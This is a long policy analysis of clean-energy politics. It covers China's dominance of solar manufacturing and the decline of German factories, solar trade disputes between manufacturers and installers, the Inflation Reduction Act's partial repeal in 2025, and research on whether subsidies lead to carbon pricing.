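By 2021 China had more than 80 percent of every stage of solar panel production, according to IEA's *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains*. Its share is largest in the early stages. According to pv magazine's *Thirty-five countries now operate GW-scale annual PV markets* (2025), in 2024 China made 97 percent of the world's wafers, the thin slices of silicon that become cells, and about 80 percent of finished panels. Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2025) lists 11 panel makers in Germany with a combined capacity of about 3,500 megawatts. At full output, they could have supplied a fifth of what Germany installed in 2024, or half a percent of what the world produced.

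Estimates of German solar jobs in 2007 range from 38,600 to 42,600. The number had passed 100,000 by 2011, then fell to a little over 30,000 by 2015. Factory closures caused only some of that loss. After the government cut the tariff, annual installations dropped from more than 7,000 megawatts to less than 2,000, so installers lost work too.

### Why the subsidy did not keep the factories

A feed-in tariff pays for electricity, so the owner of a solar roof earns the same whichever country the panels come from. In 2009 panels cost about €1.50 a watt, or €7,500 for a 5-kilowatt system. If imported panels were 20 percent cheaper, the owner would save €1,500 and still receive the full tariff for 20 years. A generous tariff let German factories sell expensive panels while panels were scarce, but it gave customers no reason to keep buying from them once supply caught up with demand.

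New competitors could also catch up quickly. Jäger-Waldau noted in 2008 that a company could buy a complete production line for silicon cells and have it running fairly soon. German engineering firms sold many of these lines. The political scientist Jonas Nahm has argued that German firms specialised in such equipment while Chinese firms became expert at scaling up production. On his account, German equipment makers prospered by supplying the competitors of German cell makers.

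The Chinese government treated solar power as a strategic sector. According to the IEA, China has invested over $50 billion in new production capacity since 2011, ten times as much as Europe, and created more than 300,000 manufacturing jobs. In 2022 its production costs were 35 percent below Europe's. Cheap electricity, much of it from coal, lowers the cost of making polysilicon, the purified raw material for solar panels, because electricity accounts for over 40 percent of that cost. A European polysilicon maker therefore has a reason to fear a high carbon price, even though it supplies the solar industry.

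### Wind turbines stayed closer to home

Solar panels are easier to ship than wind turbines. If a container holding 150 kilowatts of panels costs €3,000 to send from Shanghai to Hamburg, freight adds 2 cents a watt, little more than 1 percent of the panels' 2009 price. A turbine blade can be more than 50 metres long, so it needs a special ship and then a road convoy. Turbine makers also work closely with the suppliers of gearboxes, bearings and castings, and they often maintain their machines for years after the sale.

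These links kept more of the wind industry near its customers. Regulating for Globalization's *Solar Power v. Solar Power* (2017) contrasts investors in the Danish turbine maker Vestas, who had done "phenomenally well," with investors in Solyndra and SunEdison. The trade group American Clean Power counts more than 500 American factories that make wind turbine components.

Wind power therefore fits the theory of sequencing better than solar power. When the German machinery association defended the feed-in tariff in 1997, the industry at stake was wind. But factories near their customers also suffer when the home market shrinks. Enercon, then Germany's largest turbine maker, announced about 3,000 job cuts in 2019 after German wind construction collapsed. Turbine production also may not stay local, since Chinese companies now make most of the world's turbines, though still mainly for China.

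### Manufacturers against installers

Cheap imports divided the solar industry. A panel maker wants a tariff on its competitors' products, while an installer wants the cheapest panels available. Earlier research found that multinationals prefer open trade and that domestic firms competing with imports want protection. In *Globalizing solar*, Meckling and Hughes argue that firms specialising in a single stage of a global supply chain also tend to favour open trade, because they buy from or sell to other countries. A company selling polysilicon or factory equipment to China, for example, would lose if China retaliated against tariffs.

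SolarWorld's American subsidiary led a complaint in 2011, and the following year the United States announced duties of 31 to 250 percent on Chinese panels. China retaliated with tariffs on American polysilicon, according to *Incidence U.S. China Solar Trade War* (2024), which points out that the American duties also hurt installers and their customers.

SolarWorld led a similar campaign in Europe. In June 2013 the European Commission imposed a provisional duty of 11.8 percent, due to rise to an average of 47.6 percent in August. Installers, developers and some German suppliers campaigned against the duty, as did the German government, which feared for its car and machinery exports. The Commission settled for a minimum price of 56 cents a watt on a limited volume of Chinese imports. SolarWorld became insolvent in 2017 while a minimum price was still in force, and the EU let the restrictions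 expire the next year.

American manufacturers had more success in getting tariffs. In 2017 Suniva and SolarWorld, both facing bankruptcy, asked for protection from imports from any country. The trade commission voted 4–0 in their favour, according to Scientific American's *Why Solar Trade Policy Matters*, and in January 2018 President Trump imposed a 30 percent tariff. Most of the American solar industry, including its main trade association, had opposed the tariff.

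These victories are weak evidence of the manufacturers' political strength, because American trade law lets even a minor producer start a case. Auxin Solar, a small Californian panel maker, started one in 2022. Investigators found that five of the eight companies they examined had evaded American duties by routing equipment through Southeast Asia, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. But developers were already delaying projects because they feared the outcome, and President Biden suspended any new tariffs from the case for two years.

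The United States imposed duties on Southeast Asian panels in 2025. Four countries in the region had become assembly hubs after the earlier duties on China, and the region supplied more than 80 percent of American panel imports in 2024. According to the price-reporting company OPIS, manufacturers responded to the new duties by setting up production lines in Laos, Indonesia and parts of Africa.

The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Chinese Solar Panels and the Age of Deglobalization* argues that the American and European tariffs also had the unintended effect of leading the Chinese government to start large subsidies for solar power at home. According to IEA PVPS's *Snapshot 2026* (2026), China installed 415,000 megawatts in 2025 and now has nearly half of the world's solar capacity.

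Manufacturers and installers both still supported solar subsidies, and there is little evidence that their dispute made them lose a vote on climate policy. But the dispute took up money and attention, and made it harder for the industry to present itself as a source of factory jobs.

### How much weight do installers carry?

Most solar jobs have always been outside factories. In a 2008 study cited by Jäger-Waldau, Greenpeace and the European solar association assumed 10 jobs in production and about 33 in installation for each megawatt. On those figures, a country that installs 100 megawatts of imported panels a year keeps about 3,300 installation jobs and misses out on 1,000 factory jobs. Both organisations had an interest in high estimates, but the ratio of installation to factory jobs matters more here than the total.

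Installation also accounts for a growing share of spending on solar. A small German rooftop system cost between €900 and €1,300 a kilowatt in 2024, according to Fraunhofer ISE, while panels sold for an average of about €120 a kilowatt worldwide. Roughly nine tenths of the price went to labour, wiring, inverters, the installer's margin and other items. Some of this equipment also comes from China, but local workers install it.

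Factories have a different kind of political influence from installers because their jobs are concentrated in one place. A plant with 1,000 workers may be the largest employer in its town, whereas 1,000 installers may work for 200 small firms across a country. In May 2012, weeks after Q-Cells became insolvent, the upper house of the German parliament delayed a steep cut in the solar tariff. Some eastern states with solar factories voted for the delay even though conservatives led their governments and the cut came from a conservative chancellor. The factories had won over politicians beyond the usual supporters of green policy, as the turbine makers had in 1997, but too few to keep most of the cut out of the final law.

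Installers have done reasonably well in disputes over whether people could keep buying solar panels. They helped soften the European duties of 2013 and gained from Biden's suspension of tariffs, although they lost in 2018. In 2026, after most of the factories had gone, the German solar lobby still helped win five more years of the fixed tariff for small systems.

However, installers mainly need customers, and a subsidy brings in customers more directly than a limit on emissions does. They also have little capital at risk. An electrician who stops fitting panels can do other work, while the owner of a cell factory cannot easily use it for anything else. Installers are therefore a weaker constituency than the one Kelsey describes, which forms around investments that firms cannot reverse. Installers who also fit heat pumps are a partial exception, because a carbon price on gas and heating oil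 brings them business.

### What the cheap panels were worth

The factories were lost, but the IEA credits Chinese policies with helping to cut the cost of solar power by more than 80 percent. Panel prices fall by about 26.7 percent each time the world's total production doubles, according to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026). The world's solar capacity grew from about 23,000 megawatts at the end of 2009 to 2.26 million at the end of 2024, doubling between six and seven times. If total production grew at the same rate, a panel that cost €1.50 a watt in 2009 should have cost about €0.19 a watt in 2024.

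The actual price was about 12 cents. Part of the difference probably comes from overcapacity, which forces manufacturers to sell at a loss. They shipped 706,000 megawatts of panels in 2025 but had the capacity to make 1.26 million megawatts of cells, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. Prices may therefore rise somewhat if the weaker companies close.

The panels for a 5-kilowatt roof fell in price from €7,500 to about €600, a larger gain than any German lobby could plausibly have won for its members through higher feed-in tariffs. Solar costs were already falling and would have kept falling without China, but probably more slowly. A 2022 study in *Nature*, reported by the Pulitzer Center, estimated that global supply chains saved American installers $24 billion between 2008 and 2020.

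The cheaper panels probably did more to reduce global emissions than keeping the factories would have, because low prices also helped governments that had never subsidised solar power. Losing factories in exchange for cheaper panels looks worse for a country where organised opponents, rather than costs, hold back climate policy.

### Bringing the factories back

Losing an industry can change later policy. In *Strategies of Green Industrial Policy*, Allan and Nahm (2024) interpret recent American, European and Korean programmes as responses to China's dominance in clean energy. Governments that once subsidised solar power to cut emissions now also subsidise factories to reduce their dependence on China.

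The EU has achieved little so far. In 2022, the Commission and the industry set a goal of 30,000 megawatts of European capacity at every stage of solar production by 2025, but missed it by a wide margin. The 2024 Net-Zero Industry Act aims for Europe to make 40 percent of the clean technology it needs by 2030. It also requires governments to judge bids in some renewable energy auctions on more than price.

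In early 2024 Meyer Burger asked the German government for a bonus for buyers of European panels. Large installers such as Enpal and 1Komma5° opposed the bonus, and the government rejected it. Meyer Burger closed its panel factory in Saxony, shifted its plans to the United States and was insolvent within about a year. China has become Germany's largest supplier of solar equipment because of the decline in local production, according to EnergyMarketPrice's *Solar power in Germany reaches 106 GW by 2025* (2026), a summary of official statistics.

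The United States has done better with panels, helped by tariffs and the 2022 manufacturing tax credits. Its panel-making capacity passed 50,000 megawatts in early 2025, more than the 43,000 it installed that year. But most of these factories assemble imported cells, and the country makes few cells or wafers. India, whose production costs are closer to China's, restricts which panels many projects can use. Ontario introduced a similar restriction in 2009, but the World Trade Organization ruled against it.

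Even if solar manufacturing returned to Germany, it would create a smaller constituency than the one the country lost, because factories now need far fewer workers. The IEA expects 1,300 manufacturing jobs for each 1,000 megawatts of capacity, while the 2008 study assumed 10,000. At the IEA's ratio, factories able to supply everything Germany installed in 2024 would employ about 22,000 people.

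## The Inflation Reduction Act and its partial repeal

The Inflation Reduction Act (IRA), which Congress passed in August 2022, subsidised clean energy mainly through tax credits. Its supporters expected the new factories and power plants to create a constituency that would protect the law if Republicans returned to power. Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2024, and in July 2025 they cut most of the projected spending on the credits.

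### Tax credits for Republican districts

The IRA created or expanded 20 tax credits. A wind farm, for instance, can claim about 3 cents for every kilowatt-hour it produces in its first ten years. A 200-megawatt farm running at 35 percent of capacity would receive about $18 million a year, or $184 million in all. Buyers of new electric cars could claim up to $7,500, and factories received a credit for the batteries and solar panels they made.

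Unlike the failed bill of 2009, the law put no general price on carbon and imposed few direct costs on households. Democrats passed it without any Republican votes through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve tax and spending measures by a simple majority.

Republican districts were due to receive 85 percent of the investment and 68 percent of the jobs, according to *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS describes this as intentional, but geography would have produced much the same result anyway. Ted Fertik of the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, explains in Phenomenal World's *Energy and the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) that wind and solar farms need rural land and that much of American manufacturing has moved to southern states with weaker unions.

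Congress set no limit on how many people and companies could claim the credits, so their cost grew with use, as subsidy costs had in Germany and Spain. The Congressional Budget Office first estimated the cost at $270 billion over ten years, but later official estimates reached about $825 billion. The extra investment gave more people and companies a stake in keeping the credits, but it also increased the amount a later Congress could save by repealing them.

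### The law of July 2025

President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on 4 July 2025. Its main purpose was to extend his 2017 tax cuts, and Republicans needed savings to offset the new tax cuts and spending they added. In the House version, cuts to the clean energy credits were the second largest source of savings, after cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

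The table draws on official estimates in the two parts of the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). The estimates for power plants, factories and carbon capture run to 2033 and the others to 2034.

| Tax credit | After the 2025 law | Effect on the federal budget |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Ended for vehicles bought after September 2025 | Saves $190 billion |
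| Home solar panels and other home renewable energy | Ended after 2025 | Saves $77 billion |
| Home efficiency improvements | Ended after 2025 | Saves $21 billion |
| New clean power plants | Early deadlines for wind and solar, kept for other technologies | Saves $152 billion |
| Clean-energy factories | Kept, but with earlier end dates for wind parts and critical minerals | Saves $49 billion |
| Clean hydrogen | Construction must start before 2028 instead of 2033 | Saves $6 billion |
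| Existing nuclear plants | Kept, with limits on foreign ties | None |
| Carbon capture | Kept, and raised for carbon that companies reuse | Costs $11 billion |
| Clean fuels | Extended from 2027 to 2029 | Costs $26 billion |

American Action Forum's *Evaluating the OBBBA's Energy Provisions* puts the net saving at about $499 billion from 2025 to 2034. That is about three fifths of the $825 billion estimate, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same years.

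The wind farm in the example keeps its $184 million if the developer began construction by 4 July 2026. A developer who started a day later must have the turbines running by the end of 2027 or receive nothing. A nuclear or geothermal plant can start construction as late as 2033 and still claim the full credit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology-Neutral Clean Electricity Tax Credits Under the IRA and the OBBBA* (2026).

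### Voters near the new factories

For the IRA to win votes, people had to notice a new project and connect it with the politicians who had subsidised it. *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley, 2026) tested both steps with three surveys of 5,026 American adults in 2024. It measured how far each person lived from new wind and solar farms and from clean-energy factories already in operation. It compared people within the same state, adjusting for differences such as local income and the county's 2020 vote.

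Living near a project made people slightly more likely to notice one. In the past year, 27 percent of Americans reported a new clean energy project in their community. The fifth of respondents who lived closest to a new factory were 6.3 percentage points more likely to report a project than the fifth who lived farthest away. For wind and solar farms, the difference was 6.6 points. But people who lived nearby were no more likely to hold President Biden responsible for clean energy investment. Nationally, 41 percent held him responsible, eight points fewer than held their governor responsible.

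The finding about credit is not conclusive. For factories, the study can rule out only effects larger than 6.7 points. Living near a project raised the share of people who had noticed one by only 6.3 points, so the study can't rule out that all of these additional people credited Biden. The best estimate is still close to zero, however, and a factory is unlikely to win votes from people who haven't noticed it.

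Gazmararian and colleagues also collected public statements about 327 factory projects. The share of projects that governors commented on was 17 percentage points higher than the Biden administration's share. Republican governors commented on 59 percent of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. Companies mostly thanked governors and local officials, perhaps to stay on good terms with both parties. When Biden and his officials commented, they mentioned the 2021 infrastructure law, which some Republicans had supported, more often than the IRA.

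Two preprints examine votes rather than opinions. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) compares counties that received private investment because of the IRA with similar counties that did not. It finds no consistent reward or punishment for Democrats in the 2024 presidential, congressional and gubernatorial elections. *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* estimates that announced investments raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 0.15 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.41. In a county where 50,000 people voted for one of the two main parties, the best estimate is equivalent to about 77 extra Democratic votes, and the top of the range is equivalent to about 200.

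Comparing counties with and without new factories cannot detect an effect that was the same everywhere. If voters across the country blamed Biden's spending for inflation, the Democrats would have lost similar support in both groups of counties. Still, a governing party benefits if new projects do not lose it votes nearby. The Democrats apparently lost none near the new factories, whereas Ontario's Liberals lost votes near wind turbines.

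### Two battery plants

Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd also found no gain for Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic candidate, in counties with new clean-energy factories. To find out why, they interviewed people around two Ford battery projects for *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, published by the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy. The plant in Hardin County, Kentucky, was expected to create 5,000 jobs, or one for every 22 residents. The one in Calhoun County, Michigan, was expected to create 1,700, or one for every 78.

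Nearly everyone interviewed valued the jobs, but most credited the state governments, which had helped pay for land and offered their own incentives. Many also thought the plants no longer needed federal help. "What we've got, the money we need, it's in place," local leaders said. In December 2025, after the electric car credits had ended, Ford announced that it would switch both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many workers in Kentucky.

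Leaders of the construction and electrical unions connected the projects with federal policy, and their unions had gained members from the work. But one leader had trouble persuading his members that Trump would roll back policies that benefited them. Construction workers expect to move from site to site, so they tend to be more loyal to their union than to any one employer. That gives them less reason to fight for the subsidy behind a particular job.

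Opponents of Ford's Michigan plant already lived next to the site, so they organised before Ford had hired the people who would work there. In August 2024 three candidates who campaigned against the incumbents' support for the plant won seats on the Marshall Township board. No similar revolt happened in Kentucky, where the state had bought the site two decades earlier and local opponents had no officials to vote out.

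### Thirty-two possible rebels

In January 2025, Mihan and Fankhauser's *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?* named 32 House Republicans who might oppose a broad repeal. It scored members on clean energy investment in their districts, how competitive their seats were and how they had voted on environmental issues. Fourteen of the 32 had signed a letter in August 2024 asking the Speaker to spare the credits. With a Republican majority of three seats or fewer, Mihan and Fankhauser thought the IRA might survive in an amended form, but they warned that party leaders could pressure even the signatories into voting for repeal.

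On 22 May 2025 the House passed its version of the bill by 215 to 214. The only Republicans to vote no were Thomas Massie and Warren Davidson (Caldwell 2025, *House Passes 'Big, Beautiful' Budget Bill*), and neither was among the 32. Thirteen of the 14 signatories voted for the bill. The other, Andrew Garbarino of New York, had led the letter but fell asleep and missed the vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *The five House Republicans who didn't vote for Trump's 'big, beautiful bill'*. He had intended to vote yes. If any one of the 13 had voted no, the bill would have failed that morning.

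The Senate passed its version on Vice President JD Vance's tie-breaking vote. On 3 July the House approved the final bill by 218 to 214, and this time all 14 signatories voted for it. Massie and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania were the only Republicans to vote against it (Axios, *House passes Trump's "big, beautiful bill" after stamping out GOP rebellion*, 2025). Fitzpatrick was one of the 32, but he said he was worried about Medicaid cuts (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Mihan and Fankhauser's data show no private clean energy investment in his district.

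Investment in a district did not predict whether its representative would sign a letter. Of the 25 Republicans whose districts had attracted the most clean energy investment, only two signed the August 2024 letter. Richard Hudson of North Carolina, whose district had attracted the most, $12.8 billion, did not sign. Many of the signatories held seats that a Democrat could win, so moderate voters may have influenced them more than factories did.

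Local projects may have softened opposition to the credits. Thirty-eight House Republicans signed a letter in May 2025 calling for full repeal, and only 10 of them had IRA projects in their districts, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. But Buddy Carter of Georgia, whose district had seven projects and 4,462 associated jobs, signed letters defending the credits and then voted for the bill.

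### What the companies asked for

Companies could see how the credits affected their income much more clearly than voters could. Fertik, whose organisation supports such subsidies, describes a large lobbying campaign. Utilities were among the most prominent defenders of the credits and feared that repeal would raise electricity prices. A group of Texas power companies asked Senator John Cornyn to keep the credits for clean power, home energy and factories. Large technology companies also wanted to keep the clean electricity credits because they needed power for data centres, but they said less in public.

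Soon after the House vote, 13 Republicans who had supported the bill wrote to the Senate asking for changes. They wanted companies to keep the right to sell their credits to other taxpayers, looser restrictions on Chinese suppliers, and less abrupt deadlines. These were also the most urgent demands of clean energy companies, which concentrated their lobbying on the Senate's tax committee.

The companies got part of what they wanted. The House bill would have required wind and solar developers to begin construction within sixty days, but the final law gave them a year. Energy storage, nuclear and geothermal projects kept the full credit for most of another decade. The credit for clean-energy factories kept about half of its projected value, while the law ended the credit for home solar panels. Factories did better than installers, which is consistent with the German and American experience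 with solar manufacturing.

However, several of the best-protected credits went to industries that Republicans already favoured. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who came from the fracking industry, wanted to promote nuclear and geothermal power. The improved carbon capture credit pays companies as much for using carbon dioxide to push more oil out of the ground as for storing it permanently, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. The extended fuel credit helps biofuel producers, because the law no longer counts the indirect emissions from clearing land for crops. These industries might have kept their credits without help from the constituency the IRA created.

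### Why the credits fell

Party loyalty is the simplest explanation. The bill contained most of Trump's domestic programme, so a Republican who opposed it to save a battery plant would also have had to oppose tax cuts and border funding. Local industry had more influence on a narrower question in 2023, when the House voted 221 to 201 to overturn Biden's suspension of new solar tariffs. Twelve Democrats and eight Republicans broke with their parties. In CSIS's analysis, each solar factory in a district made its representative more than twice as likely to vote for tariffs, while the strength of solar developers in the district had no measurable effect.

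But other Republicans defied their leaders over the same bill in 2025 and won. Five members from New York, New Jersey and California threatened to vote no unless the bill let their constituents deduct more state and local tax from their federal taxable income. The leaders agreed to raise the limit. Enough Republicans had defended the clean energy credits to make the same threat, but Fertik notes that none did. Some of them, including Garbarino, also wanted the higher deduction and gave it priority. In the House bill, the deduction cost $30–40 billion a year, while cutting the energy credits raised $40–50 billion.

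Voters' uncertainty about whom to thank for a benefit may help explain that choice. A homeowner who can deduct another $15,000 at a tax rate of 24 percent saves $3,600 and sees the saving on a tax return. The credit for a battery factory goes to a company, whose workers may thank the governor for their jobs. Yet Congress also ended the credit for new electric cars, even though it went directly to taxpayers, about 488,000 of whom claimed it in 2023. Those who had already received it had nothing to lose from its repeal, and future buyers had no reason yet to organise. Australia's up-front solar subsidy survived a similar threat in 2015, but there solar companies and owners campaigned for it in marginal seats.

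The IRA may also have had too little time to build support. It was less than three years old when Congress cut it, and many of its factories had not opened. Germany's feed-in law was seven years old when the wind industry and its allies defeated a proposed cut by one vote in committee, and California had been promoting clean energy for more than thirty years before the vote on Proposition 23.

Bergquist and Shepherd doubt that more time would have changed the outcome. Both states had spent decades trying to attract carmakers to the battery sites, and Ford announced its Kentucky project before the IRA passed, so passing the law a year earlier would not have put workers in the plants much sooner. This is a good answer to people who blame the Democrats for acting too late in Biden's term, but another ten years of credits might still have built a stronger constituency.

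In *After the Green Vortex*, Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that supports nuclear power, argues that the theory itself was flawed, at least in the form Democrats adopted. In earlier versions, subsidies were temporary and would end once clean technology was cheap enough to compete. The IRA instead set its main electricity credits to last until emissions had fallen a long way. According to Nordhaus, Democrats were so confident that local investment would protect the law that they saw no need to negotiate with Republicans. He points out that the subsidies for semiconductor factories and infrastructure, which some Republicans had voted for, remained largely intact.

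The survival of the nuclear credits is a problem for this argument, since Democrats enacted them without Republican votes and Republicans kept them anyway. (Nordhaus wrote after the House vote in May, before the Senate restored the credits.) Republicans' views of each technology seem to explain the result better than whether they had voted for the subsidy. Wind and solar had also become competitive without subsidies, which gave opponents a reason to stop paying for them but also means that losing the credits will do less damage than it would have ten years earlier.

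### Subsidies and regulation

Defenders of the IRA's strategy can point out that Congress did not repeal everything, though it could have. Fertik argues that a clean energy coalition now exists and has some power, but that it was weaker than the other groups competing over the same budget. Bermel (2026), in *Glass Half Full*, notes that many advocates saw the 2025 law as the death of the IRA, although in the power sector Congress phased out the wind and solar credits but only restricted the others. If the surviving credits mostly reflect Republican preferences, however, their survival is weak evidence of the coalition's strength.

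The 2025 vote was mainly about whether companies could keep their own subsidies. It didn't include a carbon price, so it didn't show whether the companies would support one. Their failure to block the partial repeal in a hostile Congress also doesn't prove that they couldn't help a friendly Congress pass a stricter law.

The 2025 law did, however, weaken one important regulation by eliminating the fines for carmakers that miss federal fuel economy standards. Congress did this even though Tesla was the kind of company that, according to sequencing theory, should defend the rule. Tesla had once received a federal loan for clean technology, and the rule burdened its competitors. Carmakers that fall short of such standards can buy credits from companies that exceed them, and Tesla earned $595 million from selling regulatory credits worldwide in the first quarter of 2025.

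## Whether cheaper technology or stronger lobbies drive stricter policy

When a country subsidises clean technology and later tightens its emissions limits, the reason could be cheaper technology or a stronger clean-technology lobby. The difference affects what governments should pay for. If lower costs matter most, a country can buy imported solar panels and wait for resistance to stricter limits to fade. If lobbies matter most, it needs its own clean-technology firms and workers, even when imports are cheaper.

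Perhaps neither cheaper technology nor stronger lobbies matters much. Suppose five countries subsidise renewables heavily and later charge €40 a tonne for carbon, while five others subsidise little and charge €10. If voters in the first five chose both policies because they care more about the climate, the subsidies explain none of the €30 difference. Researchers call this an identification problem because the same data fit several explanations, and adding ten more countries with the same pattern would not solve it.

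### Carbon prices usually come last

The broadest evidence on the order of climate policies comes from *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022). Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff used a database of national policies in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. Fifteen of these countries had a national carbon price by the end of 2020. They sorted the policies into eight types, including regulations, subsidies, information campaigns, voluntary agreements and carbon pricing. For each pair of types, they checked which usually came first in sectors such as electricity and transport, then combined the 28 pairs into one sequence per country.

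Carbon pricing came last in 12 of the 15 countries. If the order were random, it would have come last in about two. The journal version, *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world’s largest emitters*, calls sequences towards carbon pricing "a consistent pattern in the data". However, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Spain all got their carbon price from the same EU law in 2003, so the 15 countries did not make 15 separate decisions.

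The pattern is also weak evidence about subsidies in particular. Carbon pricing came after nearly everything else, including information campaigns and voluntary agreements, which do little to create an industry. Subsidies had no fixed place in the order, and in one country they came seventh out of eight. This is what one would expect if carbon pricing were simply the hardest policy to pass.

Part of the pattern may come from how broadly the researchers drew each category. If a country adopted each of its policies at a random time over 30 years, a category with ten policies would first appear after about 3 years on average, and a category with two policies after 10 years. Carbon pricing is a narrow category, whereas "regulatory instruments" includes policies as different as building codes and car standards.

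Linsenmeier and colleagues also counted how many of the eight policy types each country had used in each of six sectors, for a maximum score of 48. Countries scored 29.5 on average when they adopted a carbon price. Countries that still had no carbon price in 2020 scored 19.7 in 2015, the average year of adoption. When the researchers paired each adopter with a random country that had not yet priced carbon, the average gap was 11 points. The link between higher scores and carbon pricing weakened once they controlled for characteristics such as income and fossil fuel reserves, so some of it probably exists because certain kinds of countries adopt more climate policies in general.

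Linsenmeier and colleagues do not claim to have shown a cause. They point out that influence could run the other way, because a government that already plans a carbon price may adopt other policies first to make it less painful. They also had to leave out Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Poland because the database is incomplete for those countries. All five introduced carbon taxes in the early 1990s, so they are the most likely exceptions to the pattern.

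After adjusting for country characteristics, they also found that countries that priced carbon more recently had fewer other policies in place when they did so. Cheaper technology could explain this, since a late adopter can buy solar panels whose development other countries paid for. But late adopters can also copy their neighbours' laws, which would produce the same trend even if costs hadn't changed.

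The study also found that countries with more policies in place began with higher carbon prices. Advocates of sequencing would predict this, but the result is sensitive to which of the 15 countries are included. The result also cannot separate the effect of lower costs from that of stronger lobbies, because the same subsidies raise a country's policy score, cut its costs and enlarge its clean industry.

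### Tests of timing

Another approach is to study year-to-year changes. One series "Granger-causes" another if adding its past values improves a forecast based on the other's own past values. For example, subsidies would Granger-cause carbon prices if last year's subsidies and carbon price together predicted this year's carbon price better than last year's carbon price alone.

Chaianong, Lilliestam and Milioritsas, in *Which drives what?*, propose to test targets, carbon prices and emission cuts in this way across several dozen countries over 20 years. They ask, for instance, whether strict policies lead to emission cuts or whether earlier cuts make strict policies feasible. Their conference abstract describes the design but reports no results. *Testing for causality between climate policies and carbon emissions reduction*, a study of Sweden from 1964 to 2021, found that the country's carbon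 tax Granger-caused emission cuts in the long run, while the Kyoto Protocol and the EU's emissions trading system did not. This finding does not show how climate policies affect later policies.

Even a clear finding that subsidies predict carbon prices might not mean that subsidies lead to them. Governments may have introduced the subsidies to prepare for a carbon price they had already decided on, much as people buy umbrellas before it rains. Neither of these studies measures the size of the clean-energy industry, so neither can show whether the industry lobbied.

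### Who passed the laws in three American states

Interviews can show the politics of a particular law in more detail. For *Building Winning Climate Coalitions*, Trachtman, Inal and Meckling interviewed 32 people about four climate laws in Colorado, Illinois and New York. Democrats had won full control of all three state governments in 2018. Clean-energy firms took part in the negotiations, mostly over provisions that affected their own business, but they mattered less than environmental groups, unions and utilities.

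Illinois passed its law in 2021 after more than two years of negotiation between a coalition of environmental groups and a coalition of unions. The unions wanted subsidies for nuclear plants that the energy company Exelon was threatening to close, and the environmental groups wanted to keep the plants' carbon-free power, so both stood to lose if the talks failed. One environmental lobbyist recalled that their side had about 15 lobbyists, when in the past it would have had three against 50. The state's largest utility, ComEd, had little influence because it had just admitted to trying for years to sway legislators by giving jobs and contracts to a powerful politician's associates.

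The Illinois law put subsidies and regulation in the same bill. It paid for nuclear and renewable power, set closing dates for fossil fuel plants and required union-friendly terms on new projects. The subsidies won the support of existing unions and plant owners, rather than creating new supporters as advocates of sequencing expect.

NY Renews, a coalition of environmental justice groups, community organisations and some unions, led the push for New York's 2019 law, which requires 70 percent renewable electricity by 2030. Utilities divided over the law according to what they sold. Consolidated Edison, which mainly sells electricity, largely supported it, while National Grid, which had a bigger gas business, fought it because it would move buildings from gas to electric heating.

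Colorado offers the best comparison because it passed two different laws in 2019. One required utilities to plan for an 80 percent cut in their emissions by 2030. Xcel, a large utility, wanted certainty about future rules and compensation for the cost of the transition, so it supported the law. The other law tightened regulation of oil and gas drilling. The industry expected many more profitable years and fought hard against it. The law passed after years of grassroots pressure, but with amendments that weakened it. The state refused only one drilling permit the following year.

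This contrast supports the cost explanation. Utilities could replace coal with cheap wind and solar power and still make money, so many of them stopped resisting. In Illinois, most private owners of coal plants accepted the closing dates because they already planned to close the plants for economic reasons. Oil producers had no comparable alternative. But cheap natural gas had also undercut coal, and clean-energy subsidies did not cause that.

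Clean-energy firms may have mattered more than the interviews suggest. Depending on how one counts, 18 to 21 of the 32 interviewees came from environmental groups, and they may have overrated their own part. Only two are listed simply as lobbyists for clean or renewable energy, and three more are listed as working for both environmental and clean-energy causes. But the researchers had little reason to play down the firms, since Meckling had helped write the article that made the case for building clean-energy coalitions.

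Trachtman and colleagues suggest that clean-energy firms held back because they might gain from a higher renewable energy target but lose from the rest of the bill. To win over unions and environmental justice groups, legislators added labour standards and required investment in poorer communities, which can make a wind or solar farm more expensive. Clean-energy firms may therefore be more important in conservative states, where these groups are weaker and make fewer demands. The researchers could not test this because they chose states that Democrats had just won. The choice also means that the change of party explains the timing of all four laws better than either costs or lobbies do.

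A broad coalition does not always win stricter climate policy. In Washington State, unions, environmentalists and community groups wrote a carbon fee together, but voters rejected it in 2018. *Building Fair Climate Solutions*, an article from RCEI, a climate institute at Rutgers University, describes a study that contrasts this effort with the one in Colorado. A coalition can offer legislators something in return for their votes, but it cannot bargain that way with a few million people who expect to pay more for petrol.

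### Do solar panels change their owners?

Subsidies could also create support among voters, if having solar panels led people to care more about climate policy. Umit (2021), in *Solar Panels and Political Attitudes*, cites an American study in which people in homes with solar panels were six to nine percentage points more likely to vote. But people who install panels tend to be richer and more concerned about the environment already.

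Umit dealt with this by following the same people over time in three large household surveys. The table shows the difference in political interest between people with and without solar panels, and then the change in a person's interest after moving into a solar household or installing panels. (In Britain, for comparison, the scale runs over four points.)

| Survey | People with panels compared with others | The same people before and after |
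|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2007–2018 | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Britain, 2008–2014 | +0.17 | −0.02 |
| Switzerland, 2013–2018 | +0.09 | −0.004 |

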